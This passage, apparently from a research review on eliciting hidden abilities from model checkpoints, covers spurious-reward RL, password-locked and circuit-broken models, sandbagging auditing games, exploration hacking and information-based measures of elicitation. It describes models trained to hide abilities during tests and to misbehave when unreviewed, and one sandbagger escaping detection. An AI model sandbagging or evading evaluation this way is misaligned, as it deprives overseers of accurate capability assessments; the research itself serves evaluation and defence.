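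Another problem that worked about as well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untuned model could usually do every step except the last, a cube root, and it gave the correct value of 12.7 in 57.8% of samples. The answer key was slightly wrong, at 12.8. With this key, the model got the training problem right almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems were still readable and accurate.

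One sail problem cannot teach the algebra, geometry and number theory in MATH-500, so the improvement must draw on what the model had already learned. Some of the improvement, though, has little to do with mathematical reasoning. The untuned model failed some problems by repeating a stray word and never giving an answer, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from training on some examples, and on the full set, to better formatting. They also trained the model with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output. Its MATH-500 score rose to 63.4%, an increase equal to about 70% of the gain from full training on the sail problem.

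Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to claims of better reasoning in this line of research, arguing that RL should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training. An evaluator should compare the tuned model's score with the untuned model's few-shot score, as after SFT.

Results for other models are less striking. Training on one example raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500, and its average score from 17.5% to 19.0%. This model was already instruction-tuned, so it probably had fewer format problems to fix. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology.

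### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Spurious Rewards* and replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several graders and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
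| any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin-toss reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from it. But the 21-point gain does not show that RL uncovered that much hidden ability. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from useless rewards or got worse, and when Shao and colleagues repeated the one-example method on other model families, it often had no effect. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

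Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute them to GRPO's clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability is 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but it reaches the lower limit at 0.72. Random increases and decreases in probability would normally cancel out, but clipping blocks more of the decreases for likely tokens, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

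Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in Python code, which it writes but does not run. It was correct in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of answers without it. During training with useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. This can explain only part of the gain in accuracy, because even a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5 points if both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy.

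*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to data leakage, also called contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But its tests for this treat any question the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion.

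Contamination and the habits of one model family are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and argues that the clipping effect is too small to produce them. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that useless rewards helped a Llama model on two logic tasks, even though that model almost never wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

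Shao and colleagues now say that large gains from random rewards in Qwen models do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. An evaluator only needs RL to reveal capability the checkpoint already has, but a recalled answer raises the score without showing that the checkpoint could solve a new problem. The problems used to test the checkpoint after RL should therefore be newer than its training data, or freshly generated.

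### RL on checkpoints from a single run

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, using both correct and random rewards. They generated new arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Each run lasted 500 steps.

Two of the checkpoints had the same raw score of 3.5%, but after RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

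RL also helped much more later in pretraining. After 34 billion tokens, RL with correct rewards raised the score by an average of only 0.4 points. At the end of general pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the raw score was still 2.5%, but RL with correct rewards brought it to between 61.5% and 90.5% in four runs. As with 801-30B-A3B, the tuned scores showed progress that the raw scores did not. Some of the gain may be new skill learned during the 500 RL steps on similar problems rather than ability the model already had, but the same training barely improved the early checkpoint's score.

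Random rewards had little effect before the mid-training stage. Five billion tokens into that stage, they raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, almost entirely because four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues, who tested a single finished base model, saw no benefit in OLMo2. It also makes a single run with random rewards a poor measure of hidden ability.

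Another experiment shows that the training problems may contribute little. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set form. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised a mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. The training included no mathematics problems, so the improvement came from better use of what the model already had. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way of producing answers, which is what an evaluator wants from light tuning.

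The timing also depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens, RL with correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions that required it to look up and combine invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. RL may work poorly on one kind of problem and very well on another at the same checkpoint, so the evaluator has to run the training separately for each ability being tested.

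## How much ability tuning recovers when the hidden ability is known

When tuning fails on a natural checkpoint, the failure is hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues found that RL barely improved their earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint at arithmetic. The checkpoint may have been unable to do arithmetic, or the training may have failed to bring out an ability it had. Without knowing the highest score the checkpoint could have reached, nobody can calculate what share of its ability the training recovered.

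Researchers avoid this problem by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They train a password-locked model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. In the recovery fraction, the score with the password is the reference score and the score without it is the raw score. An evaluator can then tune the model without using the password and measure how much of the gap between the two scores the tuning closes.

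### How to lock a model

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method. For each task they used a strong source of answers, usually a 7-billion-weight model that they had trained further on the task, and a much weaker model that they had tuned to imitate it. The weak model needed that tuning because it otherwise made no real attempt at the problems. They then trained a third model on this combined dataset:

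D = {(x, y) : y from the weak model} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y from the strong source}

Here x is a problem and y is an answer to it. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers put a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, into 80% of the examples with weak answers, so that the model would not treat any odd sentence as the password.

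They did this for four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Base of the locked model | Base of the weak model | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a fault in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
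| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | the answer key |

The team used 10% of each problem set to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for attempts to unlock and 20% for the final test. If the same problems were used for locking and unlocking, the model might simply recall the strong answers that had appeared with the password.

Some ceilings are more artificial than others. For programming, the researchers removed competition-level problems and any that GPT-4 could not solve, leaving ones that a 7-billion-parameter model had some chance of solving. For MMLU, they took the strong answers from the answer key because that produced a more robust lock.

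### What demonstrations recover

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Tuning on 512 demonstrations was not much better than tuning on four. Training on one demonstration still took many passes over the same text, between 256 and 1,024. The team chose the number of passes using test scores, which will have inflated the results slightly.

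Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Their set-up may also have contributed, since they used a learning rate ten times lower for MMLU than for the other tasks and had trained the locked model to answer badly even after a solved example in the prompt, which probably made the lock harder to remove.

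With enough good demonstrations, the tuned models came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining faults in code. On that task, the strong model had been trained partly with RL and did better than any model tuned only on GPT-4's explanations. Tuning on the strong model's own explanations almost closed the gap, so the first result was low because of the demonstrations, even though GPT-4 had written them. An evaluator who had only GPT-4's explanations would have underestimated the model without being able to tell.

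Tuning recovered less ability when the demonstrations were worse. The team tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The tuned models did better than Llama-7B, probably because they could not copy all of its mistakes, but they often stayed far below what they could do with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations did not help. The researchers point out that this result weakens a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

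These locks can be fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues tuned the locked models on a few answers from the weak model that the locked models were already imitating. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although the answers contained nothing new to learn. Some of the recovery in the main experiment may therefore come from disturbing the lock. They estimated that this was a small fraction of the total, since good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

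The one-demonstration result also holds for a model ten times the size. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team trained two versions of Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag, which means to conceal an ability during a test, and the other tried to find them among harmless models. Prompting did not reliably expose the sandbaggers. Fine-tuning on one correct answer from a Claude model, repeated many times, raised each sandbagger's performance to at least its level with the password.

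Training raised both models' scores above the level they reached with the password. One of the two, named Oak, was hiding its ability only on a set of computer security challenges. The password raised its score there by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery fraction of roughly 2.7. The password therefore gives a reference score, not a true maximum. The harmless models also improved in some cases. One gained 10 points on a graduate-level science test, so part of Oak's extra gain may reflect ordinary under-elicitation unrelated to the lock.

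Part of such a gain can also come from new information in the demonstrations. On noughts and crosses, most of the models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had been shown.

### When the demonstrations cover other problems

Evaluators often have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to test, so Greenblatt and colleagues tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested them on the rest. The area was one branch of mathematics, such as geometry, one level of difficulty in mathematics, or one group of MMLU subjects. They also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics and tuned it on only one.

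Tuning on one area usually unlocked the others about as well as tuning on all of them, although results on MMLU varied by subject. This held even when each area had its own password. However, the separate passwords produced weaker locks, especially where the model had trouble telling the areas apart, and a weaker lock is easier to remove in all areas at once.

The results from Taylor and colleagues give reason not to rely on this. The other sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and a demonstration from nearly any one of them improved its performance on the rest. Oak underperformed only on the security challenges, and demonstrations from other tasks had almost no effect there. The team looking for sandbaggers tried two such demonstrations on Oak, saw no improvement on the challenges, and classified it as harmless. Whether tuning transfers seems to depend on how widely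 the model applies the same habit of underperforming, which an evaluator does not know in advance.

### Recovery from rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without demonstrations. In each round of expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, a grader picks the 64 best attempts, and the model trains on those. Over 50 rounds, the model makes 32,000 attempts. A second method, iterated DPO (direct preference optimization), samples two attempts at each problem and trains the model to prefer the better one. The researchers could not get PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work well.

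Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, but less of it in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at competition problems, so it produced few correct solutions for the training to reinforce. When the team locked a model to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution, RL had no good outputs to reinforce. Recovery improved when the locked model imitated a better weak model, and when a short phase of supervised tuning on mediocre answers came before RL. The team advises ending that supervised phase before the validation score peaks.

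The fraction of the hidden ability that RL recovers therefore depends on how badly the model behaves at the start, as well as on how much it is hiding. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that RL can fail completely on a reasoning model trained to hold back, while supervised tuning on good examples recovers the ability within about 10 to 100 steps.

### Harder locks and conflicting replications

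An ordinary password lock is a fairly easy target because a few examples undo it. Hofstätter and colleagues set a harder target in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit breaking, which *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes as retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. When the password is absent, circuit breaking is meant to disrupt how the model processes the task internally, rather than just weaken its answer.

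Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways of recovering the ability. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the numbers passing through the model as it runs and leaves the weights alone. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter's group found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover ability on multiple-choice questions, that only fine-tuning worked on code, and that steering failed. They recommended fine-tuning.

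Two later teams tested these conclusions, and their results for fine-tuning disagree. Le and colleagues password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Scores with and without the password differed by 77 to 98 points, and fine-tuning closed between 90% and 103% of that gap on every model. This is the clearest evidence that supervised tuning can recover essentially all the ability hidden by a simple lock, at least when the answer is a single letter.

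Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got much less from fine-tuning. They used Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked, in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and measured accuracy in percent after each method:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
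|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training small changes to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt beat full fine-tuning by about 30 points or more, so the models clearly had ability that fine-tuning failed to recover. The method in the last row suggests why. It trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, in parts of the network that the researchers chose by comparing the model's activity when its ability was hidden and when it was not. Elsewhere in their study, they gave this method as many demonstrations as fine-tuning. If they did so here too, the demonstrations contained enough information,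 and ordinary training used it poorly.

The demonstrations may have been a bad match as well. Niyigaba and colleagues report drawing demonstrations and choosing settings from 400 MMLU questions, whereas the locks covered WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. They may also have used too few demonstrations, since multiple-choice tuning took a few hundred examples in the original experiments. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model gave very different scores across its five trials, as one would expect from unstable training on little data. None of this changes the result, but it suggests that the tuning recipe was at fault and that fine-tuning can still work.

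They also tested larger models that they had only instructed to underperform, and no method was best in every case. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% with five examples in the prompt and an average of 63.6% after full fine-tuning. Llama-3.3-70B scored 20.0% with the examples and 74.5% with LoRA, so an evaluator who tries only one method could underestimate a model's score by more than 50 points.

Results also disagree for circuit-broken models. On one that Le and colleagues built, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, although the password still brought accuracy to within four points of the original model's. In the table above, fine-tuning did well on one circuit-broken model and poorly on the other. The strength of the retraining probably differs from model to model. A model can still have nearly all of an ability even when a normal round of tuning recovers little of it.

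Le and colleagues also found that the scoring method can overstate recovery. They tried their own activation method on a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues. When they scored only the probabilities of the answer letters, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap. But the model's text was incoherent, and when they counted only coherent answers, recovery fell to 35%. Tests of base models often score letter probabilities, so this problem could affect checkpoints too.

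### How far a checkpoint resembles a locked model

Researchers first trained the locked model to perform a skill fully, then trained it to hide that skill in certain situations. An unfinished checkpoint may score just as low, but because it has never learned to use its knowledge in its answers, not because it was trained to hide a skill.

Before tuning, the locked model had gone through its share of the problems eight times with the password, giving strong answers each time, so the skill was recent, complete and in the right format. Greenblatt and colleagues expect tuning to need more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model. They conclude that their results are weaker evidence about innocent failures of elicitation than about deliberate ones. This caveat applies to a checkpoint that has not learned to answer questions, because its failure is innocent.

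Work on the inside of locked models supports their caution. Le and colleagues looked for the direction v in a model's activations that best separates its honest state from its sandbagging state. They then replaced an activation h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v

which removes whatever the activation had along v and writes in t, the value found when the model is honest. In a locked Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the coordinate was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from one to the other, accuracy stayed low for more than half the way and then jumped. Across the eleven models, setting the coordinate to its honest value recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap with no training at all.

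A simple password lock works much like a switch, which a single demonstration may be enough to flip. Nobody has shown that a half-trained model has such a switch between what it knows and what it writes, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Even among sandbagging models, the direction depends on how they came to sandbag. Le and colleagues found a direction in models instructed to underperform, but it recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in models fine-tuned to underperform. Since this result did not carry over between two kinds of deliberate hiding, we cannot assume that such results apply to a model that is not hiding anything.

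A checkpoint could instead turn out to be easier to tune than the locked model, which has been trained on thousands of bad answers that tuning must undo. The best evidence on this comes from a toy experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Models trained on locked data from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the skill first and the lock afterwards. Habits from the main training run thus seem harder to change than habits added later. A checkpoint's tendency to continue text instead of answering comes from its main run, so the larger number of demonstrations is probably the better guide, though even that number was small.

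Findings that depend on how tuning works, rather than on the lock, are the most likely to apply to checkpoints. Imitating poor answers should limit a checkpoint just as it limits a locked model, and RL will stall on any model that never succeeds. Single-letter answers should also remain less informative than worked solutions. The single-demonstration result and the near-complete recovery on ARC-Easy are less likely to apply, because they depend on the model already having the finished skill, hidden behind a condition. Transfer between subjects probably falls in between, since tuning on one subject can teach an answer format shared with another but can't supply a missing skill.

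Evaluators can still use locked models to check their tuning procedure. A developer can password-lock a copy of its own checkpoint on a harmless task that the checkpoint does well, then apply the planned tuning without the password. If the ability does not return, the procedure is too weak or poorly configured, and a low score on the real test is little evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. Recovering the ability shows only that the procedure can pass an easy test.

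To test whether the numbers carry over, researchers would need a model with a known ability that it has never expressed in the tested form and never learned to suppress. Greenblatt and colleagues came close, but they had taught their model to fail in the tested form. They trained it to solve mathematics problems well in English with standard notation, and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. It had never seen a correct solution in the Spanish form, yet it could produce them after a few demonstrations.

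A better version would leave out those bad answers and use a newly invented notation, which pretraining could not have covered. Researchers would take several checkpoints from one open training run, use each one's score in familiar notation as its ceiling, and count how many demonstrations in the new notation it needs to reach that ceiling. To measure how much the demonstrations themselves teach, they would tune a second model, which had never learned the mathematics, on the same demonstrations and record any rise in its score. If the checkpoints needed only a handful of examples, the results from locked models would be a fair guide to tuning budgets. A need for thousands would mean that a budget large enough to unlock every password-locked model could still miss much of a checkpoint's ability.

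## How to tell surfacing an ability from teaching it

A checkpoint that needs thousands of examples to show an ability may be learning it from them. If tuning raises a score from 12% to 41%, the evaluator does not know how much of the rise reflects ability the checkpoint already had. The difference matters for safety because someone who steals the weights can unlock an existing ability with a few examples and very little computing, whereas teaching a new one may take data that is hard to get.

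Scores alone cannot show whether tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy can rise with more data in either case. Researchers have therefore looked at how small a change to the model is enough for the ability to appear. If a tiny change is enough, the ability was probably there already, because a tiny change can't carry much information.

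### Training only a handful of weights

An earlier paper by Donoway and a partly different team, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), measures the change by the number of trained parameters. The team chose parameters at random and trained only those. With 10 to 100 parameters, tuning closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. With thousands to tens of thousands, it closed 95%. The pattern held across model families, model sizes and kinds of task, and a logistic curve fitted it. One way to write such a curve is

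recovery = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (log₁₀ N − log₁₀ N₅₀)))

where N is the number of trained parameters, N₅₀ is the number that closes half the gap, and s sets the steepness. If 50 parameters closed half the gap and 5,000 closed 95%, for example, s would be about 1.47 and 500 parameters would close about 81%.

Choosing the parameters at random before training starts is important because the tuning data can then affect the model only through the values of those N numbers. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, far too little to contain a course in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same reasoning when they measured programs in bits. Rios, Dognin and colleagues, in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, also train a random selection of parameters, but they do so to make fine-tuning more efficient.

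The number of weights changed can be misleading when training also chooses which ones to change. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero matched full fine-tuning on the largest models tested. Deleting weights could still teach a model something new, because the choice of which 4 million weights to delete out of 8 billion (0.05%) could encode tens of millions of bits.

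Another weakness of the curve is that it measures recovery against full fine-tuning on the same data, which may have taught the model something new or failed to bring out everything it could already do. If training 50 parameters closes half the gap to full fine-tuning, that half was probably existing ability, but the other half could be existing ability or something the model learned from the data.

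The number of parameters needed also depends on the method of training. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built a very small adapter called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of the original weights W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. Using RL to train 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The researchers report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

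They offer a hypothesis to explain this. If the model attempts a problem k times and each attempt is marked right or wrong, the rewards carry at most k bits about the task. A written demonstration contains far more information, but most of it concerns wording and style, and SFT makes the model learn all of it. If the hypothesis is right, a model that needs many parameters under SFT may already have the ability and be using them to imitate the demonstrations.

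Much of the apparent 15-point gain may come from the test set-up or the answer format. The gain is measured from a baseline of 76% on GSM8K, but a table in the same paper lists the untuned model at 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work. From that starting point, the best results would be gains of a few points, and SFT with 13 parameters would have lowered the model's score.

In the same table, training 196 parameters closed 87% of the gap across six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 29% for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the only model listed without an instruction-tuned label. Qwen2.5-7B-Math needed about 100,000 parameters to reach 80%. This result from one model suggests that an unfinished checkpoint may need larger updates than a finished assistant, even for abilities it already has.

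Comparing models of different sizes is another way to see what the examples contribute. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The model with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. If the traces had taught the skill, the smaller models should have gained more. But a larger model may learn faster from the same examples, so the result only suggests that the 32-billion-weight model already had the ability.

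MATS, an AI safety research program, describes a related result in which a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, gave the same 32-billion-weight model between 73% and 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. But Morris and colleagues note that rank-1 LoRA still trains about 3 million parameters on a model with 8 billion weights, so it could still teach the model new abilities.

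### Counting bits instead of weights

Parameters are a crude unit, because one parameter may store several bits of useful information or almost none. Donoway and colleagues measure the information directly with excess description length (EDL), which uses the loss on each example, in bits. The loss is 2 bits if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4, and 1 bit if the probability is 1/2.

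EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Each of the n training examples has a question xᵢ and a good answer yᵢ. The weights after training on the first i − 1 examples are θᵢ₋₁, so ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. The final weights are θ*, and L_test is their average loss on held-out examples of the same kind.

The researchers explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one, so an answer the model rates as likely takes few bits. After each answer, both copies train on it in exactly the same way. The sum in the formula is the total number of bits Alice sends. The second term subtracts the part that stays unpredictable, because even the final model can't predict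 new answers perfectly. The remainder is the information that went into the model and helps it with new questions.

Suppose two checkpoints both end with a test loss of 0.4 bits per example. The first trains on five examples, with losses of 2.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 bits, each measured just before training on that example. These add up to 4.1 bits, and subtracting 5 × 0.4 leaves an EDL of 2.1 bits. The second trains on 1,000 examples with an average loss of 1.0 bit, measured the same way, so its EDL is 1,000 − 400 = 600 bits. The two now predict answers equally well, but the second absorbed almost 300 times as much information. The first needed so little that it very likely had the ability already.

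The bits per example are much closer, at 0.42 and 0.6, so comparing only those figures would hide the difference. But if the first checkpoint continued training to 1,000 examples, the extra examples would take 0.4 bits each but add nothing to its total, which would stay at 2.1 bits, or 0.002 per example.

Memorizing the training set does not raise EDL. Suppose the answers are random letters from A to D. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it, and a new one still takes at least 2 bits after any amount of training, so the EDL is about zero. A negative value usually means that training went on too long and made the model worse at new questions.

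An EDL near zero can therefore mean that the model had little left to learn or that the tuning didn't work. An evaluator has to read it together with the change in performance. A low EDL with a large gain suggests that the model already had the ability. If performance doesn't improve, the evaluator learns very little from a low EDL.

Just 2 or 3 bits of information could greatly change a score. Suppose a checkpoint gives equal probability to eight ways of continuing a test question, such as answering it, writing another question or adding a comment, and each begins with a different word. One example provides 3 bits, which could be enough for the checkpoint to continue every later question in the intended way.

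### How the bits add up with more examples

Measuring EDL at several training set sizes is more informative than measuring it at one. When tuning brings out an existing ability, most of the gain comes from the first examples, so the bits absorbed per example fall steadily as the set grows. When tuning teaches a new ability, Donoway and colleagues expect the bits absorbed per example to rise at first.

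A collecting problem can explain why the bits per example rise and then fall. Suppose a task involves K separate concepts, and the model must see an example of each before it can handle that concept. Early on, most test questions involve concepts it hasn't seen, so the test loss stays high and little of what it has learned helps. As it sees more concepts, each example helps with more of the test. The bits per example peak after about 1.79 × K examples, or about 180 examples for 100 concepts, when the model has seen roughly 83% of the concepts. After that, most examples repeat something it already knows.

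Learning the answer format can disguise this pattern. In an invented case, the format costs 2 bits per answer at first and takes 10 examples to learn, while the ability costs 1 bit per answer at first and takes 1,000 examples. If both losses fall in a straight line, as Donoway and colleagues assume in their own simplified model, the totals come out like this:

| Training examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
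|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 510 | 0.26 |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 examples would see the figure per example drop from 1.0 to 0.15, as it would for an existing ability, even though almost all the teaching comes later. This early drop is a particular danger with unfinished checkpoints because they have so much format to learn. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer, here the letter after ANSWER, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

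*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the experiments behind the theory. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching an ability from scratch took orders of magnitude more information for comparable results. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues say the models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion.

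The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. The researchers first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured EDL on a related task. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. Since the task stayed the same, the change must have come from what the model already knew. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as expected. None of the listed task types involves the long sequences of actions that agents carry out, where the two patterns might be harder to separate.

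In the same experiments, LoRA fell clearly behind full fine-tuning once the information absorbed passed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, but only above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For an adapter with 65,536 parameters, those limits would be about 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and more than 65,000 bits for teaching. Donoway and colleagues regard the reason for these thresholds as an open question. Limited storage is unlikely to explain the lower threshold, because *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

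### Comparing with a control

No fixed number of bits or parameters separates existing abilities from new ones, so an evaluator can compare the task of interest with a control known to be new to the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed such a comparison for behaviors that a model shows only in unusual circumstances.

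Their method trains a random fraction p of the parameters, usually for 100 steps, on blatant examples of the suspected behavior. A second language model then scores how strongly the tuned model shows it. To allow for behaviors that are hard to learn in any case, the team divides this by the score after training with all the parameters available:

R = score with fraction p trained / score with all trained

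They call R recovered elicitability. The comparison is the same measurement on a control model that lacks the behavior, or on a control behavior that the model does not show. Unlike the recovery fraction, R does not subtract the score before tuning, so R is higher for a model that already showed a little of the behavior.

The researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped mentioning obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten kinds of prompting attack, and none let them distinguish these models from harmless controls. After they trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, every model with a hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control. The difference was usually largest when they trained 3% to 10% of the parameters.

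The researchers then tested habits that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. In a large search, another team had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters, because the model learned none of the behaviors, and when they trained all the adapter's parameters, because it learned all three.

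Results were similar for Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that tends to express distress in long conversations. Training 5% of the parameters brought out distress about as fully as training all of them, while two control behaviors, answering in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25%. But in a separate comparison with other models, bringing out Gemma's full distress required training 15% to 25%, so the fraction needed varies even for one model and one behavior.

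These controls are not perfectly matched. Answering in Greek changes nearly every token, which may take more parameters regardless of the model's existing habits. Qwen's developers presumably trained it not to recommend hard drugs, and that training could make the behavior slower to appear. The evaluator also has to guess the behavior in advance and supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behavior, and they do not claim that it is a reliable auditing tool yet.

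Their study also concerns tendencies, and all the models could already produce the behaviors it studied. An evaluator of an unfinished checkpoint wants to know about abilities, but could use the same design. An earlier checkpoint from the same run, saved before the ability could plausibly have developed, would be a natural control model. The control task could use invented rules that appear nowhere in the training text, tested in the same format as the real task. If the model needed 3 bits to learn the real task and 600 to learn an equally difficult invented one, prior knowledge would be the obvious explanation. This has not yet been tried on checkpoints.

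### Where the distinction blurs

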